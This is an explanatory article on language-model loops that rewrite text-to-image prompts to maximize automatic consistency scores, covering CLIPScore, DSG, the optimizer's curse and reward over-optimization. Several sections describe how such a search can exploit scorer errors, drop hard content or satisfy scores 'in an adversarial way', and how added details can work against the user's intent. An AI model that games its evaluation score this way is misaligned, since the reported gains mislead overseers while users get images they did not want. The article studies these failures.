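# Language-model prompt optimization against text-to-image consistency scores

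## How a prompt-rewriting loop works and what it maximizes

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Because the picture depends heavily on the prompt's wording, researchers have used language models to rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. One family of these systems chooses among rewrites using a consistency score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches a prompt. The language model proposes wordings, the generator makes images from each, and a scoring program grades the images. The system then keeps the wording with the best score, and the whole process can run without a person looking at the images.

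It is easier to check that the score rose than to establish that the user got an image closer to the one she wanted, partly because the scoring program's only information about what she wanted is the prompt she typed.

### What generators get wrong

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. Such a model starts from random noise, called the seed, and removes a little of it at each of about fifty steps, using the prompt to guide each step, until an image is left. The same prompt with a new seed produces a different image, so a prompt corresponds to a range of images, some of which may fit the description better than others.

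Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, list the usual ways an image fails to match its prompt. An object may be missing, or the number of objects may be wrong. An attribute may be missing or applied to the wrong object, as when a request for a white cat and a black dog yields a white dog. The objects may also all be present but not in the relation the prompt describes. Their conference slides illustrate this last failure with an image for the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut" that contains a horse and an astronaut, but the horse is not riding the astronaut.

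A user who gets such an image can try another seed or change the words. Trying more seeds doesn't change the odds, so a generator that puts the horse on top in one image out of twenty will keep doing so at that rate. Prompt rewriting aims to improve the odds across all seeds by finding better wording.

### From hand-written prompts to automatic search

At first, users rewrote prompts themselves, a practice that became known as prompt engineering. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022), an ethnographic study of people who make art with these systems, sorts the phrases they add to their prompts into six types and notes that some are far from intuitive. A well-known example, cited in *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), is "trending on artstation", which refers to a website where artists show their work. Users had found that adding this phrase improved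 their images, even though it describes nothing in the scene.

*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) automated prompt engineering with Promptist, a language model that rewrites prompts. Promptist was trained first on hand-engineered prompts and then by reinforcement learning, using rewards for its own rewrites. The scores are used to adjust the model's weights during training, so the trained model can rewrite a new prompt without a scorer. The main goal was to produce attractive images, with the added condition that they stay faithful to the original prompt.

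The other approach that led to these loops needs no training. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called OPRO, in which a language model receives a problem description and a list of earlier attempts with their scores, worst first. The model proposes new attempts, a program scores them and adds them to the list, and the cycle repeats. The method worked on small mathematical problems but failed on larger ones. Every language model tested found the shortest tour through ten points, but none found it for fifty. OPRO was mainly used to search for instructions that help a language model solve school arithmetic problems. With the best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", the model solved 80.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 71.8 per cent with the familiar "Let's think step by step."

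In 2024, Mañas and colleagues applied this kind of search to images under the name OPT2I. The list now holds rewrites of one user's prompt, each scored by the average consistency of the images made from it. The search stops when a rewrite reaches the target score or the budget runs out. Unlike a trained rewriter, OPT2I does all its work at the time of use, for one prompt, and changes no weights.

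Earlier prompt searches on arithmetic problems could maximize accuracy directly because the answers were known. An image generated from a prompt such as "a horse riding an astronaut" has no answer key, so another model has to score how well the image matches the prompt. The accuracy of those scores limits how much the search can improve consistency.

### Scoring by embeddings

The older family of consistency scores compares an image and a text as wholes. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built theirs on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. One network turns an image into a list of 512 numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length; these lists are the embeddings. Training pushed the embeddings of an image and its own caption to point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs to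 point apart. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings therefore serves as a measure of fit. With $c$ for the text embedding and $v$ for the image embedding,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0).$$

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the cosine so that scores run from roughly 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most of their values lay between about 0 and 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75.

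The score was designed for judging which caption best describes a given image. Prompt optimization instead holds the text fixed and varies the image. The formula works the same way in both cases, but the original evidence for the score came mostly from photographs captioned by people or programs, not from generated images.

CLIPScore is fairly good at detecting which objects are present. In one test, Hessel and colleagues paired each correct caption with a copy in which a single noun phrase was wrong, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. CLIPScore can be less reliable for relations between objects. Mañas and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP sometimes behaves like a bag of words, responding to which words occur and much less to how they are combined. Such a score may hardly distinguish a horse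 riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse.

The scale also shifts with the style of the image. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a value of 0.3 is low for a realistic image and high for pixel art. If so, a prompt rewrite that made an image more photorealistic might raise its score without changing what the image depicts.

A single score also has a practical drawback in a search loop, because it doesn't show the language model what to fix. Mañas and colleagues found CLIPScore too coarse for this reason and tried a decomposed version, which splits the prompt into noun phrases, scores each phrase against the image, and averages the scores. In their example, the prompt "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow" becomes "a bike", "the ground" and "snow", which leaves out "lying" and "covered". An image of a clean bike standing upright beside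 a snowdrift could therefore score as well as one that matches the prompt.

### Scoring by questions

The newer family of scores turns the prompt into a list of questions that a vision model answers from the image. Of these, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) score of Cho and colleagues matters most for prompt rewriting.

A language model prepares the questions in three steps. It first breaks the prompt into the smallest claims that could be true or false of an image. Each claim concerns an entity (there is a motorcycle), an attribute (the motorcycle is blue), a relation between two entities, or a global feature such as bright lighting. It then rewrites each claim as a yes/no question whose right answer is "yes". Finally, it records which questions presuppose others. For example, asking whether the motorcycle is blue makes sense only if there is a motorcycle. Cho and colleagues call the presupposed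 question the parent and the dependent question its child.

The score is the share of questions that receive a "yes", subject to one rule. With $m$ questions,

$$\text{DSG}(p_0, I) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j(I),$$

where $p_0$ is the prompt that supplied the questions, $I$ is the image, and $a_j(I)$ is 1 if the vision model answers "yes" to question $j$ and no parent of question $j$ has scored 0. Otherwise $a_j(I)$ is 0.

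The bike prompt gives three questions. The questions about the bike's position and the snow are both children of "Is there a bike?". Four possible images score as follows.

| Image | Is there a bike? | Is the bike lying on the ground? | Is the bike covered in snow? | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered bike on its side | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow-covered bike standing upright | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
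| Clean bike standing upright | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Snowy field with no bike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule about parents matters in the last row, where the image has no bike. Without the rule, a vision model might answer "yes" to the snow question because the image contains plenty of white, and the image would score 1/3. Vision models often contradict themselves on such images. Cho and colleagues show one that answered "no" to "Is there a car?" and then "yes" when they asked whether the car was playing soccer. The rule also raised the vision models' agreement with human raters, from 65.2 to 73.8 per cent for the best of the three models compared.

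The score depends on how the language model divides the prompt into questions. If it had also asked "Is there snow?" as a separate question, the empty field would have scored 1/4 instead of 0. Cho and colleagues found differences of this kind between the generated questions and those of human annotators, but judged them minor. In a sample of 30 prompts, the generated questions covered every claim the annotators had identified, and 92.2 per cent of the questions matched one of those claims.

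A DSG score moves in steps. The bike prompt allows only four values for a single image, and longer prompts allow more. The test set that Cho and colleagues published has 1,060 prompts and 8,258 questions, or about eight per prompt, so one wrong answer typically lowers or raises the score by an eighth. A score of 1 means only that the vision model output "yes" for every question. Mañas and colleagues report that all their optimized rewrites of "four teacups surrounding a kettle" reached 100 per cent on DSG while the images still had the wrong number of teacups.

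### The objective

Let $p_0$ be the original prompt, which the user typed, and $p$ a rewritten prompt. Let $g(p)$ stand for the range of images that the generator produces from $p$ as the seed varies, and $S$ for the consistency score. The search looks for

$$\hat{p} = \underset{p \,\in\, M(p_0)}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{I \sim g(p)}\big[\, S(p_0, I) \,\big],$$

where $M(p_0)$ is the set of permissible rewrites and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over seeds. In words: among the permissible rewrites, choose the one whose images have the highest average score against the original prompt.

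Nobody can generate an image for every seed, so researchers estimate the average score from a few images. Mañas and colleagues use four per rewrite. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, with the same ten seeds for every rewrite. Suppose the original bike prompt yields three images of an upright snowy bike and one with no bike. Its average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/4, or 0.5. If a rewrite yields two images that fully match the prompt and two with the bike upright, it averages 0.83 and scores higher than the original, even though half of its images are still wrong.

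In the formula, the rewrite $p$ appears only under the expectation, where it determines what the generator receives. The scorer receives the original prompt, $p_0$. This difference is essential. If the scorer graded each image against the rewrite, the language model's surest way to a high score would be to delete whatever the generator has difficulty rendering. For example, the rewrite "a snowy field" produces about one question, which almost any generator can satisfy, so the image would score 1. Against the original prompt, the same image scores 0 because it contains no bike.

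Trained rewriters can follow the same convention. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) defines a reward with two parts, the gain in attractiveness and the relevance of the image made from the rewrite to the original prompt.

Scoring against $p_0$ keeps the optimization tied to the user's original words. Kim and colleagues say this ties it to the user's original intent, but that is true only to the extent that the words express the intent.

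Kim and colleagues define $M(p_0)$ as the prompts that preserve the meaning of $p_0$, and Mañas and colleagues define it as the paraphrases that a language model can produce. In both cases, the restriction exists only as an instruction. Mañas and colleagues ask their language model for paraphrases that keep the meaning and tell it: "Favor substitutions and reorderings over additions." The objective has no term that penalizes a rewrite for ignoring these instructions.

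### Intent, prompt, rewrite and image

Suppose a user wants a picture of a child's red bike lying on its side on a city pavement at dusk, under the first snow of the year. This is her intent. She types "a bike lying on the ground, covered in snow", which is the original prompt. It leaves out the colour, size, location and time of day, perhaps because they seemed obvious to her. The language model might turn it into the rewritten prompt "An old mountain bike lies on its side on a forest path, its frame half buried in thick snow." The generator then produces an image from the rewritten prompt, and the bike in it may or may not be lying down.

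Something can go wrong at each step. The user may leave part of her intent unstated, the language model may change what she did state, and the generator may not follow the rewrite. The consistency score compares the image with the original prompt, not with her intent or the rewrite.

A rewrite can drift from the original prompt in two ways. A contradiction removes or reverses something the prompt states. If the prompt describes a snow-covered bike lying on the ground, "a snow-covered bike leaning against a fence" is a contradiction because it changes the bike's position, and "a bike lying on the ground" is one because it omits the snow. An unrequested addition specifies a detail the prompt left open, such as making the bike an old mountain bike or placing it on a forest path.

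The objective penalizes contradictions but not unrequested additions. If the generator follows a contradictory rewrite and the vision model answers correctly, the image of the leaning bike scores 2/3 and the rewrite is likely to lose to a better one. Cho and colleagues require the questions to cover only the contents of the prompt, and they tell their language model to leave out anything the prompt does not explicitly describe, so no question concerns the forest. The red bike on the pavement and the mountain bike on the forest path therefore both score 1, even though only one of them is right for this user.

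Some additions help the generator do what the user asked. In the slides of Mañas and colleagues, the rewrite that finally put the horse on the astronaut specified that the horse's legs were wrapped around the astronaut's body. The user had not mentioned legs, but the detail describes what riding would look like. A rewrite from Kim and colleagues, who used DSG as the score for that search, is a mixed case. The original prompt has a raccoon holding a cane and a garbage bag, and the rewrite makes the bag large, black and separate from the cane. Keeping the two objects apart plainly serves the request, but the bag's colour was the user's choice. When Kim and colleagues optimize instead for a score that predicts which images people will like, "A car drives on a road" becomes a cream-colored classic car in a sunlit Mediterranean landscape with olive trees and lavender. These additions don't seem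 to help anyone recognize a car on a road.

Adding details to a prompt can narrow the range of images the user gets to choose from. A bike in a picture must have some colour, but if the prompt doesn't name one, the colour can vary with the seed. Over ten seeds, the generator might produce several kinds of bike, including a small red one that the user could pick. After the rewrite, most of the ten are likely to be old mountain bikes in a forest, and asking for more images will not help her much.

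## Theory: four assumptions behind a higher score

The usual argument for prompt rewriting is that the score rose, so the images serve the user better. The bike on the forest path showed that this doesn't always follow. For the argument to work, four assumptions have to hold:

1. The original prompt states what matters of the user's intent.
2. The scorer tracks faithfulness to the prompt on the images the search reaches, not only on ordinary ones.
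3. The rewrite that measured best is truly among the best.
4. What the rewrite adds is harmless to the user.

If one of these assumptions fails, the images may still have improved, but the higher score is no longer good evidence that they did. The third assumption is the easiest to examine because arithmetic is enough to show when it fails.

### Selection error

Four images give only a rough estimate of a rewrite's average score. If the scores of single images from one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of four has a standard error of 0.2/√4, or 0.1. For a rewrite picked at random, this error is as likely to be upward as downward. But the search picks the rewrite with the highest measured score, which favors rewrites whose scores were overestimated.

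Take the budget of Mañas and colleagues, 150 rewrites with four images each, and suppose that rewriting achieves nothing, so that all 150 have the same true average as the original prompt. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of 150 independent normal draws lies on average 2.649 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears better than the original by

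$$2.649 \times 0.1 \approx 0.26$$

while being no better at all.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for business decisions, where a firm that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes only that each option's error averages zero, so errors need not be normal or independent. For prompt rewrites, the proof compares the winner, which has the highest measured score, with the truly best rewrite, which has the highest true score. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the truly best rewrite's, and its true score is no higher, so its error (measured score minus true score) is at least as large. The truly best rewrite's error averages zero because that rewrite is not selected by its measured score. The winner's error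 must therefore average zero or more.

The effect grows slowly with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculate an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten, figures that Ben-Haim reprints. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 in 2007.

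Rewrites presumably do differ in quality. Let their true averages vary around the original's with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured averages then vary with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.05²), about 0.112, and the winner appears 2.649 × 0.112, or about 0.30, better than the original. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of such a gain is real. When both quality and luck are normally distributed,

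$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{apparent gain} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{luck})}.$$

The expected true gain here is 0.30 × 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.01), or about 0.06, so the reported gain is about five times too large. The other 0.24 is selection error. Choosing the winner was still sensible because no other rewrite on the list has a higher expected score.

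A researcher could apply this correction to her own results. The spread among images from the same rewrite gives the variance due to luck, and subtracting that from the variance of the measured averages leaves an estimate of the variance in quality. She could also generate more images per rewrite, which makes the estimate more accurate and the choice better:

| Images per rewrite | Images in total | Apparent gain | True gain | Selection error |
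|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The apparent gain falls down the table while the true gain doubles, so a more careful search can look less successful.

Held-out seeds give a trustworthy estimate of the gain with fewer images. After the search ends, the researcher generates new images from the winner and from the original prompt and reports only the scores of these images. With 100 new images from each prompt, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03, which is just small enough to detect a true gain of 0.06. This takes 200 extra images instead of 14,400. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest measured average tends to overstate even the best true value on the list, and that scoring the winner on independent samples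 removes this upward bias. He cites a classifier with a true error rate of 50 per cent that appeared to have one of 41.7 per cent, because the estimate came from the best of several settings. New seeds correct the reported gain but don't change which rewrite the search selected. The winner of the four-image search still has an expected true gain of 0.06, although a search with more images would probably have found a better rewrite.

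These figures depend on an idealization that real scores don't fit, because scores can't exceed 1 and many prompts start close to that limit. The 2,000 captions of everyday photographs that Mañas and colleagues took from the MSCOCO collection averaged 86.54 per cent on DSG before any rewriting, so the average could rise by at most 13.46 points, about half of the 0.26 calculated above. The limit reduces selection error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the bike prompt yields a fully correct image 70 per cent of the time and an upright bike otherwise, for a true average of 0.9. Four images will all be correct with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. If the errors are independent, a search that tries five rewrites per round, none better than the original, has about a 75 per cent chance of finding one that scores 1 in the first round, at which point it would stop.

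The errors are probably not independent, though. Mañas and colleagues used the same four seeds for every rewrite wherever the generator allowed it. If a seed tends to give good images whatever the wording, it helps all the rewrites equally. If half of the error variance were shared in this way, the 0.26 would fall to 0.19. But fixed seeds could also let a search build on luck, because a near copy of a lucky rewrite may also score high on the same four seeds. Mañas and colleagues saw no substantial difference when they repeated experiments without fixing the seeds.

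### Goodhart's law and the scorer's mistakes

New images remove luck, but they leave in place any mistake that the scorer makes repeatedly. The measured average of a rewrite $p$ has three parts:

$$\bar{S}(p) = F(p) + B(p) + e(p).$$

$F(p)$ is how faithful the images from $p$ really are to the original prompt, $B(p)$ is the scorer's average error on those images, and $e(p)$ is the random error from the choice of seeds. Scoring $p$ on held-out seeds replaces $e(p)$ with a new error that averages zero, but leaves $B(p)$ unchanged because the rewrite, generator and scorer are the same.

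DSG can produce such errors in two ways, and Mañas and colleagues give an example of each. For the prompt "A bowl full of tomatoes sitting next to a flower", the vision model answered that an image contained a flower when the "flower" was a bouquet made of tomatoes. If a rewrite led the generator to make tomato bouquets on most seeds, the vision model would repeat its mistaken "yes" on every new batch of images. The other error arises before any image exists, when the language model derives questions from the prompt. It derived "Is the horse on the hay?" from "A horse and several cows feed on hay". A rewrite that led the generator to put the horse on top of the hay would gain that point on any number of new seeds, even if the horse were not eating.

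Suppose the earlier example also includes scorer error, with $B$ varying between rewrites independently of true quality but with the same standard deviation, 0.05. With four images per rewrite, the winner now appears 0.32 better. About 0.22 of that is luck, 0.05 is real improvement and 0.05 is scorer error. On new seeds the gain drops to about 0.11, half of which is still scorer error. Using 100 images per rewrite doesn't reduce the scorer error. The search then selects more reliably for whatever raises the score on average, so real improvement and scorer error both grow to about 0.09.

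This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote in its common form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A scorer can do well in an ordinary test and still mislead a search. Suppose it badly overrates the images from one rewrite in fifty and judges the rest correctly. It is right on 98 per cent of randomly chosen rewrites, but a list of 150 will contain about three that it overrates, and the search is likely to pick one of them. The usual evidence for a consistency score is agreement with human raters on a standard set of images, which doesn't show how accurate the score is for the rewrites a search ranks highest.

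Detecting a scorer's errors requires a human rater or a held-out scorer. A second scorer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. If two vision models both mistake a bouquet of tomatoes for flowers, comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

### How far over-optimization can go

In the example above, searching harder always brings some real improvement along with the false kind. Gao and colleagues found a worse pattern in language models, where the true quality of the selected answers rose and then fell, which they call over-optimization. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model (a network that rates answers) with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its ratings the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against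 each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

One of their two methods, best-of-n, resembles a simple prompt search. The language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy's favourite is kept. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

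$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then found that it predicted runs with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

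Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because under the rule for true and apparent gains given earlier, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length stops helping. Similarly, a search for higher-scoring images may produce pictures on which nobody has checked the scorer.

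*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also described these methods, with another model's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that, in theory, the achievable gain in true reward from optimizing a proxy grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more true gain and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest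 proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, although $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0. Under either fit, additional comparisons bring diminishing returns, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by a factor of only 1.4 over that five-hundredfold range.

The general lesson, though not the specific numbers, applies to prompt rewriting, because a search loop also selects by an imperfect score and a better scorer should allow a longer search. Keeping the best of 150 independent paraphrases corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.0, well inside the range Gao and colleagues tested, but the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of a consistency score are unknown, so 150 could fall on either side of the peak. The best-of-n formula doesn't hold for a loop that builds each round on earlier winners, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods.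 DSG also has a maximum score, reached when every answer is "yes", and further search can't raise it.

Exploitation is also easier in Mañas and colleagues' method than in best-of-n, because their language model is given the DSG questions and the vision model's answers and can aim its next rewrite at a particular failed question. In best-of-n, the language model writes its answers without any feedback from the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they advised caution in applying their curves to stronger models.

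### Does readable text limit exploitation?

A defender of prompt rewriting can reply that these loops have far less freedom than most systems that exploit a scorer. Someone who can change individual pixels can often alter a neural network's answer without visibly altering the picture. Training the generator's weights on a score also gives great freedom, and in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that it produced duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. A prompt rewriter can only choose among images that an unchanged generator makes from fluent sentences. Those images should mostly resemble the images researchers used to test the scorer, and the rewrites most likely to produce a bike lying in the snow are those that describe one clearly.

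This is a good reason to expect less exploitation, and perhaps no decline of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. It suggests that $B(p)$ varies little between readable rewrites, but doesn't show that it is constant. An ordinary generator produced the tomato bouquet without altered pixels or retrained weights, so a rewrite could exploit the score just by making such images more common. A rewrite could also change the style, since "pixel art" is fluent and CLIPScore's scale shifts with the style of the image. Mañas and colleagues observed that optimizing for consistency sometimes changed the artistic style, and they warn that a search may satisfy their scores "in an adversarial way".

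How well the defence works depends on how much the scorer's errors vary across the rewrites a particular model produces, and this variation has to be measured.

### What the original prompt leaves out

Now suppose that the scorer never errs and the search can generate unlimited images. The woman who wants a child's red bike on a city pavement types the same prompt as a man illustrating a story about a mountain biker lost in the woods. Every image gets the same score for both of them, so nothing in the scores would lead the search to choose the forest rewrite for him but not for her, although it suits only him. Even perfect scoring doesn't solve this, because the difference between what they want is not in the prompt.

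The consistency score can rise while a user's chance of getting the image she wants falls. Suppose she wants a small red bike, but her prompt doesn't specify one. Half of the images from her prompt match it and, independently, one bike in five is small and red, so one image in ten meets both conditions. The rewritten prompt raises the share of images that match her prompt to 90 per cent, but only one in fifty of its bikes is small and red, so fewer than one image in fifty meets both. If she generates ten images, her chance of getting at least one that she wants drops from 65 to 17 per cent. The score improves by the same amount for a user with no opinion about the bike, whose share of acceptable images rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

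The argument for rewriting can hold even when the prompt is incomplete. If the rewrite had fixed the bike's position and left the mix of colours and places as it was, the woman would be better off, even though she never mentioned red. She is worse off because the rewrite changed something she cared about but hadn't written down. If the prompt had stated everything she cared about, she wouldn't mind which path the bike lay on. Unrequested additions therefore do harm when the first and fourth assumptions both fail. Reordering a sentence may also do harm by changing which colours the generator tends to produce.

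A prompt can also fall short in ways unrelated to additions. If the user chose the wrong word, a rewrite that follows it more closely takes her further from what she wants. The prompt also rarely shows which details matter most. DSG gives an upright bike covered in snow and a clean bike lying on the ground the same score, 2/3, although she may find one usable and the other worthless. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiment. Their gold reward defines what counts as correct, so their curves don't measure any difference between the labels and what people intended.

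The best defence of additions is that they may match what the user wants. Many users who ask for a bike in the snow have no particular bike in mind, and some will prefer a detailed scene to a bare one. The original prompt didn't guarantee the woman a pavement either. How much the lost variety matters to her depends on how often the language model's additions match what she wanted.

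## Search experiments: a language model rewrites one prompt many times

### How OPT2I searches

A search begins with the user's own prompt. In OPT2I, the loop built by Mañas and colleagues, the generator first makes four images from that prompt. In the earlier example, three images showed an upright, snow-covered bike and one showed no bike, so the average score was 0.5, or 50 out of 100. The program also averages the scores for each question across the four images, which gives 75 for "Is there a bike?", 0 for "Is the bike lying on the ground?" and 75 for "Is the bike covered in snow?"

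The program then sends the language model the prompt, its overall score and the score of each question, and requests five paraphrases that keep the meaning and score higher. The paraphrases should focus on the elements that the images lack and avoid additions where possible. In this example, the bike never lies down in the images, so one rewrite might put that detail first by opening with "Lying on its side".

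The generator makes four images from each rewrite, and the vision model answers the same three questions about every image. The next request lists the five best prompts so far, which may include the original, in ascending order of score. The search ends when a prompt reaches a perfect score or after 30 rounds, so it generates at most 150 rewrites and 600 images.

Most searches end sooner. With the language model Llama-2, Mañas and colleagues needed an average of 7.34 rounds for an MSCOCO caption and 20.27 for a prompt from PartiPrompts, a collection of artificial and often unrealistic prompts designed to test generators. These searches took about 10 and 28 minutes per prompt, respectively, on NVIDIA V100 processors. The average PartiPrompts search therefore used about 100 rewrites and 400 images.

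### The gain over blind paraphrasing

A search that tries 150 wordings could succeed because the scores guide it or just because it tries so many. To separate these explanations, Mañas and colleagues ran a paraphrase baseline. The language model wrote 150 paraphrases of the original prompt at once, without receiving any scores, and the researchers kept the one that scored best.

The experiments tested both methods on the 2,000 MSCOCO captions and on 185 prompts from the four hardest categories of PartiPrompts. Llama-2 or GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts. Of the two image generators, LDM-2.1 encodes the prompt with CLIP, and CDM-M encodes it with a larger language model. The gains below are in DSG points, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column divides the paraphrase gain by the OPT2I gain.

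| Prompts | Language model | Generator | Best paraphrase | OPT2I | Paraphrase share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts | Llama-2 | LDM-2.1 | +19.22 | +22.24 | 86% |
| PartiPrompts | GPT-3.5 | LDM-2.1 | +19.09 | +19.77 | 97% |
| PartiPrompts | Llama-2 | CDM-M | +22.24 | +24.93 | 89% |
| MSCOCO | Llama-2 | LDM-2.1 | +10.67 | +11.21 | 95% |
| MSCOCO | GPT-3.5 | LDM-2.1 | +10.53 | +10.85 | 97% |
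| MSCOCO | Llama-2 | CDM-M | +10.53 | +11.07 | 95% |

OPT2I scored higher in every comparison, but blind paraphrasing achieved at least 86 per cent of OPT2I's gain each time. The paper's headline improvement of up to 24.9 per cent comes from the third row of the table, where paraphrasing alone gave 22.24 points.

The methods could not differ much on MSCOCO because its captions started close to the maximum score on average, and about 40 per cent of them already had a perfect score. When Mañas and colleagues left out the perfect ones, OPT2I with Llama-2 and LDM-2.1 gained 18.63 points and paraphrasing gained 17.74. On PartiPrompts, where only about 10 per cent of prompts started out perfect, the gains after the same exclusion were 25.39 points for OPT2I and 21.95 for paraphrasing. Feedback seems to help most with prompts that the generator handles badly.

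All these figures probably overstate the real improvement. The reported gain is the winning rewrite's score minus the original prompt's, measured by the same scorer that chose the winner and, by default, on the same four seeds. The gain therefore includes any scoring error or random variation that helped the rewrite win. CDM-M couldn't generate batches with fixed seeds, so its rewrites were tested with different noise, which increases the effect of chance on which one wins.

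The paraphrase baseline has the same problem, so the difference between the columns is more trustworthy than either column alone. Both methods had up to 150 chances to score well by luck. If luck inflated both scores by about the same amount, the three-point advantage in the first row is still evidence that feedback helps, even though the 22 points are poor evidence of how much rewriting helps. But luck may have affected the two methods differently, because only OPT2I can build on a rewrite that scored well by luck.

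### Where the advantage of feedback comes from

Unlike the paraphrase baseline, OPT2I gives the language model information about which questions the original prompt failed and how later rewrites scored. To test the original prompt's scores alone, Mañas and colleagues showed them to the language model and then requested all 150 rewrites in one round. On PartiPrompts with Llama-2 and LDM-2.1, this gained 19.69 points, barely more than the baseline's 19.22. With CDM-M the gains were nearly equal, at 22.25 and 22.24, and with GPT-3.5 this method did slightly worse than the baseline.

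Almost all of OPT2I's advantage on these prompts thus came from the later rounds. This is a little surprising, since knowing that "the bike is never lying down" might seem most useful. Perhaps a language model can easily identify the fault but can't predict which wording will correct it in a particular generator, so it has to try several.

With a total of 150 rewrites, more rounds with fewer rewrites each generally did better, but 150 rounds of a single rewrite did worse. Mañas and colleagues measured this with their decomposed CLIPScore, which scores noun phrases separately, rather than with DSG. On the same measure, the exact instructions made little difference, with four versions giving gains between 9.68 and 10.34 per cent.

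The average rewrite improved little on the user's prompt, and early in the search it was often worse. With Llama-2 on the full set of MSCOCO captions, the average DSG score of a round's rewrites didn't exceed the original prompt's until round 23. On PartiPrompts, that average never rose more than 5 points above the original's, while the best rewrite in a round gained up to about 17. Selecting a rewrite by its score therefore matters a great deal, and any scoring error that changes the selection directly affects the result.

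Another experiment also showed the weakness of the average paraphrase. Mañas and colleagues made 600 images per prompt with each of three methods and compared only those with the highest DSG scores. OPT2I produced the best selection, followed by the unchanged original prompt and then by paraphrases written without feedback. Mañas and colleagues suggest that random paraphrases may stray too far from what the user meant. For a user who needs one good image and can use a scorer to pick it, trying more seeds worked better than paraphrasing without feedback.

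Mañas and colleagues also varied the number of images used to score each rewrite. When they fixed the seed and used only one image, the best rewrites improved much more than with four or ten images. However, a rewrite can be fitted to one noise pattern, and that gain may not carry over to another. Without fixed seeds, scores from a single image were so noisy that the search progressed slowly. Four images performed about as well as ten, so they settled on four.

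Mañas and colleagues tested whether rewriting makes images more alike, which could happen because the language model settles details that the user left open. They compared 8,000 generated images with real photographs, using two measures. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the photographs the generated images cover, and precision estimates how many of the generated images look like photographs. With Llama-2, LDM-2.1 and DSG, recall rose from 47.2 to 54.4 per cent, meaning that the collection as a whole became more varied, while precision fell from 81.6 to 79.0 per cent.

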